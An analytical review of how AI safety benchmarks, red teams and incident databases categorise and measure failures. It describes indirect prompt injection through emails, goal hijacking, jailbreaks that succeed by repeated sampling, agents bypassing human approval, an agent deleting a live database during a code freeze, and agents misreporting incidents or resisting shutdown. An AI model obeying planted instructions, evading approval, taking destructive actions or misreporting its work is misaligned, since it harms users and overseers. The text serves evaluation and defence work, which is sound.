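| Category | Refusal rate in main table | Prevalence | Printed result | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
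| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The appendix suggests that the main table swapped the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence but left the prevalences in place. In the appendix, the refusal rate is 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, and with these rates the formula gives 0.0115 and 0.0012, respectively. A reader of the main table would conclude that harmful answers about violence are about ten times as common as those with sexual content, when the appendix implies the opposite.

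It is less clear whether multiplying a category's share of chats by the model's failure rate on test prompts gives the frequency of harmful answers in that category. That frequency is the product of three quantities: the share of chats in the category, the share of those in which the model should refuse, and the share of those in which it fails to. The formula assumes that the model should refuse in every chat in the category, and that it fails to do so as often as it does on the test prompts.

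Both assumptions are doubtful. A chat with sexual content may be a love scene in a novel, which many companies would let a model write. If the model ought to refuse in only 30% of these chats, the estimate falls from 0.0115 to about 0.0035. The AIR-Bench prompts also differ from typical requests. Their designers made the risky intention obvious, which probably makes refusal easier, and added dialects and appeals to authority to make refusal harder. Ordinary users may be vaguer or build up to a request over several messages. These errors could partly cancel out, but we can't tell from the benchmark alone.

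A company could instead grade a random sample of its own chats, without needing the formula. This works well for common categories, but the company would have to read about 2,000 chats to find one about self-harm. Test prompts are therefore a sensible way to learn about rare requests, provided they resemble real ones.

Yu and colleagues accept that WildChat may be unrepresentative and say they want to demonstrate a qualitative pattern rather than estimate risk precisely. This defence is stronger for comparisons where the estimated difference is large. They estimate that harmful answers with sexual content are about 1,000 times as frequent as those about self-harm, and only very large errors would reverse that order. The estimated gap between sexual content and violence is only about tenfold, and a different definition of "sexual content" might close it.

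They also write that the reweighting preserves model rankings. It does so within a category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same prevalence, but it can change the ranking on totals. In their appendix, Claude 3 Opus has an average refusal rate of 85% across the four categories, and Llama 3 Instruct (8B) has 83%. But Opus refused fewer prompts in the most common category, sexual content (69% against 80%). Adding up the calibrated frequencies gives about 20 harmful answers per 1,000 queries for Opus and about 14 for Llama, so a purchaser comparing totals would choose Llama despite its lower average refusal rate.

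It seems better to write equal numbers of prompts for each category and weight the results afterwards, so that different users can apply different weights to the same results. Yu and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, drawing prompts in proportion to real use. But if 4,000 prompts matched the WildChat prevalences of these four categories, about 3,430 would concern sexual content and only 29 self-harm, which would make the rate for self-harm almost useless.

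Frequency also leaves out severity. Yu and colleagues illustrate how to include it with a rough estimate of copyright liability for a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that try to get around a model's safeguards, the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, the number of queries in a year and a typical damages award of $31,591. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year. But that award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to rare, enormous awards, and expected liability should be calculated from the ordinary average. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread they report, the ordinary average would be about 13 times as high.

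Another of their examples concerns American teenagers who ask chatbots for advice about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the "good" standard in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm is about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, because the calculation assumes that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. Per conversation, the same figures imply a burden about 30% lower for the OpenAI model. The total is the right figure for a public health agency deciding which company to call first, but a school choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation.

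### Twelve models on four benchmarks

If different benchmarks ranked models in much the same order, it would matter less which categories they used. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested this as part of a survey of 40 benchmarks for agents. They ran twelve models on three benchmarks and used published results for the same models on a fourth:

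- **AgentHarm:** the user asks the agent to carry out a harmful task, such as fraud. Li and colleagues used 50 tasks.
- **AgentDojo:** this tests indirect prompt injection while the agent carries out a harmless request. The sample had 50 cases from each of five work settings.
- **InjecAgent:** this also tests indirect prompt injection. Li and colleagues used 50 cases in a harder setting, because most models had almost no failures in the basic one.
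- **ODCV-Bench:** nobody attacks the agent or asks it for anything harmful in so many words. It has to meet a performance target and may break ethical or legal rules to do so, in 40 scenarios with two versions each.

Each benchmark measures unsafe behaviour in its own way (for the two injection benchmarks it is the share of attacks that succeed), and higher scores are worse. Five of the twelve models show the main reversals:

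| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok has the worst score on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, but the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score on ODCV-Bench, but ties for the worst on AgentDojo. Llama has by far the worst score on InjecAgent, but the second best on ODCV-Bench.

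To measure agreement across all four benchmarks, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W. Each benchmark ranks the models, and one adds up the ranks that each model receives. If all the benchmarks agree, these totals differ as much as possible and W is 1. If every model has the same total, W is 0. For m benchmarks and n models,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their mean. Llama's AgentHarm run never finished, so the calculation covers the eleven models with complete data. The result was W = 0.10, with p = 0.94.

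With four benchmarks, a W of 0.10 means that the rankings are, on average, slightly negatively correlated. Without ties, the mean rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of benchmarks. Here that is (0.4 − 1)/3 = −0.2, so on average a model that ranks well on one benchmark ranks slightly worse than average on another. Unrelated rankings would give a mean correlation of zero and a W of 0.25. The p-value of 0.94 is the probability that unrelated rankings would produce a W at least as high as the one observed, so there is no evidence of agreement.

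The exact value of W is a little uncertain. Ranks reconstructed from the published scores, which are rounded to two decimals, give about 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties, both below 0.25.

Li and colleagues regard the result as consistent with four independent dimensions of safety, but failing to find agreement does not prove independence. With eleven models, W must reach about 0.46, equivalent to a mean correlation of 0.28, to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a weaker correlation. InjecAgent barely distinguishes the models, because ten of the eleven tie at zero and Grok's score of 0.02 represents a single failure in 50 cases. On AgentHarm, many models score too closely for 50 tasks to separate them.

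There is better evidence that AgentDojo's ranking isn't just noise. The models come out in similar orders in four of its five work settings, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.92. (Only five models completed the fifth.)

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail every time on AgentDojo but never on InjecAgent, which tests the same kind of attack. Li and colleagues explain the AgentDojo scores by saying that capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, but this is hard to reconcile with the InjecAgent results. The attacks in the InjecAgent sample may be easier to recognise, or there may be a scoring error. Li and colleagues calculate the AgentDojo score by subtracting the benchmark's "security" figure from 1. If that figure counts successful attacks rather than failed ones, the AgentDojo scores are reversed and the three models resisted every attack. Reversing them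 back would raise W to about 0.45, or 0.56 with the correction for ties, which is moderate agreement. This is a conjecture, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on W = 0.10 until somebody has checked the raw outputs.

The scores are also an outdated guide to which model to use. Developers have since released or announced successors to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, and the models in the original AIR-Bench results are even older.

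Even without W, however, it is clear from what the benchmarks test that "safety" means different things in different ones. Li and colleagues sort the 40 agent benchmarks by where the pressure to misbehave comes from. In 13 it comes from the agent's environment, such as planted content, in 9 from other agents, in 8 from the incentives of the task, in 6 from the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, and in 4 from a user who asks for harm. 24 of the 40 don't measure whether the agent remains useful, so an agent that did nothing could get an excellent score. Someone who learns only that a model did well on "a safety benchmark" doesn't know which of these failures it avoided, or whether it was still useful while avoiding them.

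Defenders of narrow benchmarks can reply that no single test has to cover all of this. A company whose agent reads customers' emails needs to know whether the agent will follow instructions planted in them. It has less reason to care whether the agent would help its own staff commit fraud, so a poor correlation between AgentDojo and AgentHarm is not a defect for its purposes. Ghosh and colleagues similarly restrict AILuminate's results to specific hazards and uses, and write that its taxonomy was not designed to assess the risk of actual harm. Users can leave out sexual content or specialised advice where these aren't hazards, so an adult fiction service need not lose marks for sexual content.

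This reply is right, but it depends on the test cases representing the narrow category well, which the category's name doesn't guarantee. The company with the email agent would find two benchmarks for indirect prompt injection. Unless the AgentDojo column is reversed, GPT-5.4 never obeys planted instructions on one of them and always obeys them on the other. The company would have to find out which benchmark's attacks look more like the emails its agent will receive, or write its own attacks.

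## How red teams categorise what they look for and find

A company that red-teams by writing its own attacks needs different categories from those used in a benchmark. Benchmark designers use a heading such as "self-harm" to decide which prompts to write and where to count the answers. A red-teamer with two weeks to break an email assistant needs headings that help them decide what to try next: the attacker, the technique, the weakness it exploits, the component with that weakness and the attacker's goal. They can change any one of these to create a new attempt.

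Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, explain how Microsoft's red team does this. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It describes an operation under five headings:

- **System:** the model or application under test.
- **Actor:** the person the team imitates, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user.
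- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the stages of the attack, the methods at each stage, and the steps someone would need to reproduce it.
- **Weakness:** the vulnerability that makes the attack possible.
- **Impact:** what follows from it, such as stolen data or harmful content.

In one of their examples, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose assistant summarises the inbox, and the summary then includes a malicious link. The technique is indirect prompt injection, and the weakness is that language models struggle to tell instructions from data. If the team keeps the weakness but replaces the scammer with a colleague whose email happens to contain the sentence "forward this to everyone", it has a second test, this time without an attacker. (The scheme has no heading for the affected component, so the team has to infer it from the system and the weakness.)

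Although impact comes last in the scheme, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting there and working backwards, because testers who start from attack techniques are less likely to find failures that matter in use. The same model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with fiction. Knowing what the system can do also helps testers rule out some attacks. A small model that can't read a particular encoding can't follow malicious instructions written in it, so testing it with that encoding would probably waste time.

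### Findings that fit no category

A red team succeeds when it finds a failure that fits none of the existing categories, because it has found something nobody had thought to test. The same failure is a problem for a benchmark, which has no rule for scoring it, and adding one would make new scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues claim that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking, mainly because test sets measure harms that somebody has already defined, while a model with new abilities may cause harms that nobody has defined yet. Their example is a test of persuasion, in which the red team combined a language model with speech software to see whether it could run a phone scam from start to finish. They produced a working prototype. The "impact" entry for this case reads "User falls victim to a scam", but the account mentions no victims, so the entry is a prediction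 about what a scammer could achieve.

The argument is sound but limited. The paper doesn't count how many of the 80 operations found a new kind of harm, and three of its five case studies concern familiar ones: illegal content, gender stereotypes and a well-known type of software flaw. The review by Yu and colleagues also showed that some benchmarks aren't confined to predefined risks. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe red teaming and benchmarking as complementary, because a harm that a red team discovers can become a category in the next benchmark.

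### Three lists of things to try

Red teams rarely start from a blank page. Three public lists are in common use for AI agents, and they divide the subject differently.

MITRE ATLAS organises attacks into tactics, which are the stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and techniques, which are ways to complete a stage. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), ATLAS grew out of a matrix that Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations drew up in 2020. The September 2025 version had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

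That version also introduced a label for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that a red team has made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a further expansion in May 2026. According to the summary in MITRE's *Blog Posts*, it included new techniques, new case studies and a filter for these evidence labels. A defender with little time could use the filter to start with techniques that attackers already use, while a red team looking for future problems might prefer those that have worked only in research.

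Stages also help in finding where to interrupt an attack. When MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, to ATLAS, it looked for "chokepoint" techniques that many attackers rely on. The vocabulary fits less well when there is no attacker. In one operation, Microsoft's red team played users who were grieving or thinking about self-harm, and observed how a chatbot answered. In the record, this role-play comes under the tactic "Defense Evasion", although a grieving user isn't trying to evade anything.

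The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is organised by mechanism rather than by stage. Kumar and colleagues attached its codes to the records in the Agent Incident Registry. A list of ten is easy to remember and to work through in a meeting, but a new mechanism has to replace an old one or share its heading.

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025 version) divides 27 failure modes in two ways. The first separates security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. The second separates "novel" failures, which are unique to agents, from "existing" ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

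| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6 modes, such as one agent impersonating another | 4 modes, such as an organisation losing knowledge it has delegated to agents |
| Existing | 10 modes, such as indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning | 7 modes, such as hallucinations and amplified bias |

Dividing failure modes into novel and existing helps a team that already tests chatbots see which tests it lacks. The division does not show which failure modes matter most, since Bryan and colleagues call indirect prompt injection, which is in the "existing" row, potentially the most significant failure mode for agents.

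The list also mixes techniques such as prompt injection, weaknesses such as incorrect permissions, and harms such as lost knowledge. One attack could easily involve several entries, for example if an injected instruction corrupts an agent's memory and the agent later misuses permissions it should never have had. This overlap makes the list a poor basis for counting failures, but it matters little when searching for them, because finding the same flaw under two headings is better than missing it.

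A year of testing changed the list. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories:

- compromised components in an agent's supply chain, such as tool descriptions with hidden instructions;
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent;
- agents that gain privileges by making false claims to other agents;
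- images or screen elements that mislead an agent operating a graphical interface;
- material that enters a session early and biases later steps;
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools;
- disclosure of an agent's capabilities or internal design.

The category for disclosed system details shows how a red team's categories can differ from an incident analyst's. An agent that reveals the names of its tools may have harmed nobody, so an incident database would have little reason to record the event. But the category is useful to the red team because such disclosures make further attacks possible. In many of its most damaging attacks, the testers first had to extract these details, often just by asking.

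Goal hijacking has a similar justification. The 2025 list already included compromised agents, but Microsoft found that this category didn't separate how an attacker gets in from what they want the agent to do clearly enough. An attacker may redirect an agent's goal without fully compromising the agent, so a team that tested only for full compromise could miss this.

Microsoft describes the new version as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", but also wants red teams to treat the seven additions as mandatory areas to cover. These positions are compatible as long as covering a category means seriously testing for it and managers don't take a fully ticked list as proof that the system is secure. A tick shows only that someone tested for that category, and its value depends on how thorough the testing was.

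### Counts that follow the search

Microsoft reports that bypassing human approval was the failure its testers exploited most consistently, "at very high frequency". The announcement gives no counts, and even exact counts would be hard to interpret, because testers choose where to spend their time and good testers return to what has worked before. A category can therefore dominate the findings because it is the weakest part of most agents, because testers favour attacking it, or both.

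*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared the attack stages described in 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on traditional cybersecurity red-teaming. All the AI papers described exploiting an AI component, and none of the cybersecurity papers did. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system or exploiting an ordinary software flaw. Part of this contrast may be true by definition, since a paper that attacks no AI component would hardly count as AI red-teaming. Still, anyone who counted weaknesses from the AI papers alone would conclude that AI products have no ordinary software flaws.

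Microsoft's testers found an outdated component in an AI application that processes videos. An attacker could exploit it by uploading a crafted file and possibly reach internal resources. The record for this operation uses codes from general cybersecurity lists and none from ATLAS. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI and cybersecurity red teams should merge, because attackers take the easiest route whether or not it goes through the model. They also report the opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that applying cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on it.

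Researchers sometimes use the taxonomy itself to direct the search. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that checks each action an agent proposes and lets the agent continue, asks a question or stops it. They trained it on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent at work. Each violation has labels on four facets: which safety rule the agent broke (12 categories), what kind of mistake it made (10), what harm resulted (10) and where the pressure to misbehave came from (8).

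Some categories had few or no examples, so Gu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6, write 512 more unsafe trajectories, each paired with a harmless version that differs at the decisive step. They aimed 328 of these pairs at errors their monitor was making and the other 184 at gaps in the taxonomy. As a result, the share of reporting faults, in which an agent misstates or omits something important, such as an incident, grew 7.9-fold. The share of faults in keeping track of the current state grew 3.6-fold, and the share of violations in which the pressure came from the agent's stored memory grew 2.7-fold.

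None of this is evidence that agents had begun to misreport more often. A few additions can also multiply a rare category's share. For example, if the original data had contained 1,000 unsafe trajectories, 5 of them with reporting faults, then 55 more with such faults among the 512 new trajectories would have raised the share from 0.5% to about 4%, or about 7.9 times the original share.

For training, the skew is an advantage, since a monitor can't learn to recognise a failure that is missing from its training data. Gu and colleagues report that the monitor trained with the extra trajectories missed fewer violations and interrupted less harmless work. The same data would mislead an insurer who wanted to know which failures are common. Environmental harm was still almost absent after the additions, but that doesn't show how often agents cause it.

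### What an attack success rate measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusion that the system with the lower rate is safer. Red teams and researchers often draw that conclusion after reporting a rate for each system or method. A success rate looks more reliable than a share of findings because it has a denominator.

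Their analysis concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The goal is the underlying request. An attempt is one version of that request sent to the model, together with the model's response. A judge, either a person or a program, decides whether the response counts as a success. In this literature, the attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attempts that succeed, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal.

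The number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose a red team has 100 goals, and each attempt at any of them succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others. With one attempt per goal, the expected success rate is 1%. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success for a given goal is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

so the expected rate is 63%. The system is exactly as vulnerable as before. About 100 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, which is still 1%, but they are spread over some 63 goals.

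Converting a rate for one attempt into a rate for 100 in this way requires every goal to be equally difficult. If one goal succeeds every time and the other 99 never do, the rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. In experiments with Meta's Llama 2 chat models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the randomness of the answers left the success rate for single attempts at around 20%, except at the highest settings. But the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose, because more of the requests had some small chance of success.

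Comparisons of attack success rates can mislead when the methods get different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, succeeded on 89% of goals, against 31% for a well-known rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method drew 392 responses for each goal and kept the most promising one, while the rival method got one response. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. The rival method had also gone through 500 rounds of optimisation before that one response, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test would give it 392 attempts drawn from those rounds.

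Perhaps the simplest check on a sophisticated attack is to see how often repeating the plain request also works. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, at a high level of randomness, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had reported success rates of 88% for the best method on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies didn't use identical judges, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of these methods may come from repeated attempts.

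Two rates can be meaningfully compared if the quantities behind them are comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Conceptual coherence includes using the same number of attempts. The right number depends on the attacker, so rates based on different numbers of attempts can both be legitimate, but they measure different things. Someone who has downloaded a model can try thousands of times, whereas someone who has to get a fraudulent email past a bank's assistant may get one chance before the bank notices.

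The validity of a success rate depends partly on the requests tested. The study of 17 methods reported a success rate of over 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in this category and found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two clearly would not. A high success rate on such requests may show only that the models answer reasonable questions.

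It also depends on the judge. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it mistakes for successes. Suppose attacks on two systems really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On system A it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, for a measured rate of 46%. On system B the figures are 90% and 30%, for a measured rate of 60%. System B looks considerably less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Something similar has happened in practice: in one study, two automated judges often took a harmless style of answer from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and rarely made this mistake with other models.

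The name "attack success rate" can mislead because papers use it for different measures. Gu and colleagues use it for the share of unsafe trajectories that a monitor fails to interrupt in time. A monitor can score well on this measure by interrupting almost everything. ShieldAgent, one of the monitors they tested, missed only 4.7% of unsafe trajectories but also flagged 65% of safe ones. The smaller version of StepSafe missed 27.6% of unsafe trajectories and flagged 20% of safe ones.

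### What one finding establishes

These problems don't affect a red team that only wants to show that something can go wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues describe such findings as a kind of "existence proof" and exempt them from their criticism. A single successful attempt shows that a failure is possible for that version of the system, with those settings and permissions, and for an actor with that much access. The record should also include the number of attempts, because a failure on the first attempt warrants a different level of concern from one on the 5,000th.

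For ordinary software flaws, this is often all a developer needs. The testers could explain how the flaw in the video application worked, and the developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Harmful text is more difficult to diagnose. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that after one harmful response, a team may still not know how likely the prompt is to produce another, why it worked, or whether everyone would agree that the response was harmful.

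Some failures can't be identified from a single case. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, one picture of a male boss with a female secretary would not have proved bias. The testers wrote prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender, sent each one 50 times, and labelled the people in the images by hand. To identify this kind of failure, testers need to know how often the pattern appears and have some view of what an unbiased rate would be.

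Finding no failure is much weaker evidence than finding one. If a failure occurs in 1% of attempts, a team that makes 100 independent attempts still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. If all 100 attempts find nothing, the team can rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but only for the kind of attempt it made, and another technique might work the first time.

The same caution applies after a repair. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording a weakness that nobody knows how to fix as a class, and each working attack as a separate instance. One such weakness is the tendency of image classifiers to misread slightly altered pictures. A developer who blocks an instance can repeat the attack to confirm that it now fails. The class remains open until somebody has tried variants of the attack, and many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix that would close the class.

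## How incident databases classify what went wrong

The labels in an incident database depend on what a journalist, a vendor or a court chose to write down, because the people who assign them can't rerun an incident to check their diagnosis, as a red team can rerun an attack.

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The incident is now record AIR-2025-0061 in the Agent Incident Registry. Before counting it, Kumar and colleagues had to decide whether it belonged in the registry, whether it was already there, how many records to create for it, and how to handle facts that no source mentioned.

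### From published report to coded record

The registry requires a mechanism specific to agents and also leaves out deepfakes, disputes over training data and most jailbreaks that only produce text. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories and court records, and required a working link and a word-for-word quotation as evidence of each event. They excluded 52 leads without this evidence from their statistics. The quotations show that someone made each claim, but the claims could still be false.

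The AI Incident Database has a broader rule for including incidents. According to Paeth and colleagues, the harm only has to be alleged, so editors can record a disputed event without deciding who is right. They also accept deepfakes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which uses a language model to classify the database's incidents, finds that the systems involved were most often used to make deepfake videos. Differences between the two collections' totals therefore partly reflect their different rules.

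Many events are never reported, so incident databases never consider them for inclusion. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told TIME that all the world's reporting covers only a fraction of the harm people experience from AI.

The next step is to merge duplicates. The best-known events attract the most stories, so counting stories would overrepresent the events journalists find interesting. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, puts the number of reports in the AI Incident Database at 6,173. The database has about 1,600 incidents, or roughly four reports for each. For the registry, Kumar and colleagues looked for candidates with the same identifier, source or quotation, the same vendor and date, or similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed match.

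Merging requires deciding what to count. A record in the registry can stand for an event, a whole campaign of attacks, a coordinated advisory or a single vulnerability. A research demonstration with more than 30,000 downloads and another in which code ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't consented each count as one record. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about harm.

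Such choices make database sizes hard to compare. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated) lists more than 16,600 entries in the OECD's monitor and more than 1,500 in the AI Incident Database as of July 2026. The OECD's monitor has about eleven times as many entries, but it groups news articles automatically and includes hazards as well as incidents, so the ratio does not necessarily reflect the difference in recorded harm.

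Finally, coders fill in the fields, but the sources often lack the information they need. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, no source mentions whether a safeguard held or failed, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487. Kumar and colleagues point out that people seldom report controls that worked, so a failure rate calculated from the other 97 records would make safeguards look worse than they are. Treating a blank as "no safeguard" would be an even bigger mistake.

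### What each scheme asks about an event

The main schemes differ in the question they answer and in who assigns the labels:

| Scheme | Question | Who assigns the labels |
|---|---|---|
| CSET harm taxonomy | Was anyone harmed, and in what way? | Two people, independently |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | What technical fault produced the failure? | Annotators with technical expertise |
| MIT causal and domain taxonomies | What kind of risk is this, and did a person or an AI cause it, intentionally or not? | A language model |
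| OECD monitor | What harms and hazards are in the news, where, and who is affected? | A language model |
| AIAAIC | What has gone wrong or caused controversy, in which sector and system? | Editors, by hand |
| Agent Incident Registry | How did the agent come to act, and did a real party suffer? | One curator, with a second reviewer |

CSET's definition of harm changes how sectors compare in the AI Incident Database. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show results for all the incidents that CSET's annotators coded and, separately, for those that met the definition. Among all coded incidents, law enforcement has 16 and education has 15. Among those that met the definition, law enforcement has 14 and education has 6. Both charts are accurate, but a policymaker would see similar numbers of incidents in the two sectors in the first chart, and more than twice as many harmful incidents in law enforcement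 as in education in the second.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy classifies incidents partly by the technology involved and the cause of failure, which news reports rarely include. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes how annotators fill in these details. They first identify the system's goal, which is nearly always clear. Then they look up which technologies and faults were found in earlier incidents with the same goal, and combine this with their own expertise to infer the likely technology and cause.

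In one example, a Palestinian man was arrested after he posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, which translated it as "attack them". The system's goal was clearly translation. Earlier translation failures in the database include gender bias in Google Translate and a racial slur from a Chinese app. From these incidents and the news reports, which mention neural networks and the difficulty of Arabic dialects, the annotators inferred that the causes were "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".

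This is a sensible way to diagnose a single incident, but it makes the counts harder to interpret. A label stored for one translation failure influences how other annotators label the next. Ten translation incidents labeled "Limited Training Data" may therefore provide much less evidence than ten separate investigations would.

In the pilot, which covered 41 incidents, annotators marked 48.68% of their labels as "known" and the rest as only "potential". Pittaras and McGregor attribute this nearly even split to the lack of technical detail in incident reports. The overall figure probably overstates how often annotators could establish methods and causes, which are harder to identify than goals. Each incident had on average 1.20 labels for goals, 2.43 for methods and 3.78 for causes. If practically all the goal labels were "known", then only about 39% of the method and cause labels combined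 were.

Annotators have since coded many more incidents, 188 of them by the time Paeth and colleagues wrote. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the most frequent labels but gives no overall total. Only three incidents have a "potential" goal. For technical failures, the five most common "known" labels were used 232 times in total, and the five most common "potential" ones 110 times. "Known" labels could be more common because annotators now have better sources, have become more confident, or chose incidents with clearer causes. Counting the rarer labels could also change the comparison. A "known" label means that the annotator is almost certain of it, even if no one has examined the system.

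### Risk categories applied to past events

Researchers at MIT built their causal and domain taxonomies to organise risks described in the literature, most of which had not yet happened. The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether it comes from an AI or a human, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. All three distinctions are useful for sorting possible risks. But people mostly hear about AI failures once a product is in use, and the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 958 of 988 incidents (97%) under "Post-deployment", so that label does little to tell incidents apart.

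Many of the incidents in the 97% may involve faults that were present at release. The taxonomy gives coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment risk, and such an error may not injure anyone until after deployment. The figure could therefore mislead an analyst into thinking that testing before release is unimportant.

Mylius (2025) notes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the domain taxonomy has no categories for some harms that policymakers care about, including physical injury, financial loss and property damage. His tool, which became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, therefore adds a severity scale for ten types of harm adapted from CSET. A language model first summarises the reports, identifies the harms and classifies the risk. In a second request, the model rates severity from the list of harms alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The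 model also writes a short justification for each decision so that people can trace its mistakes.

Classification is also difficult because risk categories can depend on a company's rules as well as on the event. McGregor divides incidents into attacks on AI systems, misuse and accidents, but notes that misuse becomes a security incident if the model wasn't supposed to answer the request. The same scam email could count as misuse of one model and as a security failure of another. When the AI Incident Database reviewed incidents from early 2026, its editors put seven cases under failures of agents and workflows and five under cybersecurity and adversarial use. They placed overlapping cases by their "main posture", and moving two cases from the first group to the second would have made the second group larger.

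### How far coders agree

Raw agreement between coders can be high simply because one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two coders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they sort 100 incidents into "intentional" and "unintentional" and agree on 80. Each uses "unintentional" 70% of the time. By chance, both would choose it for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of incidents and both would reject it for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

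Correcting for chance agreement matters most when most incidents fall into one category, as in MIT's timing facet. Two coders who each chose "Post-deployment" 97% of the time would agree on 94% of incidents by chance. If they actually agreed on 95%, kappa would be only 0.14.

For ordered categories, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports weighted kappas from a pilot in which two experts independently coded ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU AI Act. The severity figure is based on 100 ratings from each expert, because they rated ten types of harm per incident, while the EU figure is based on only ten.

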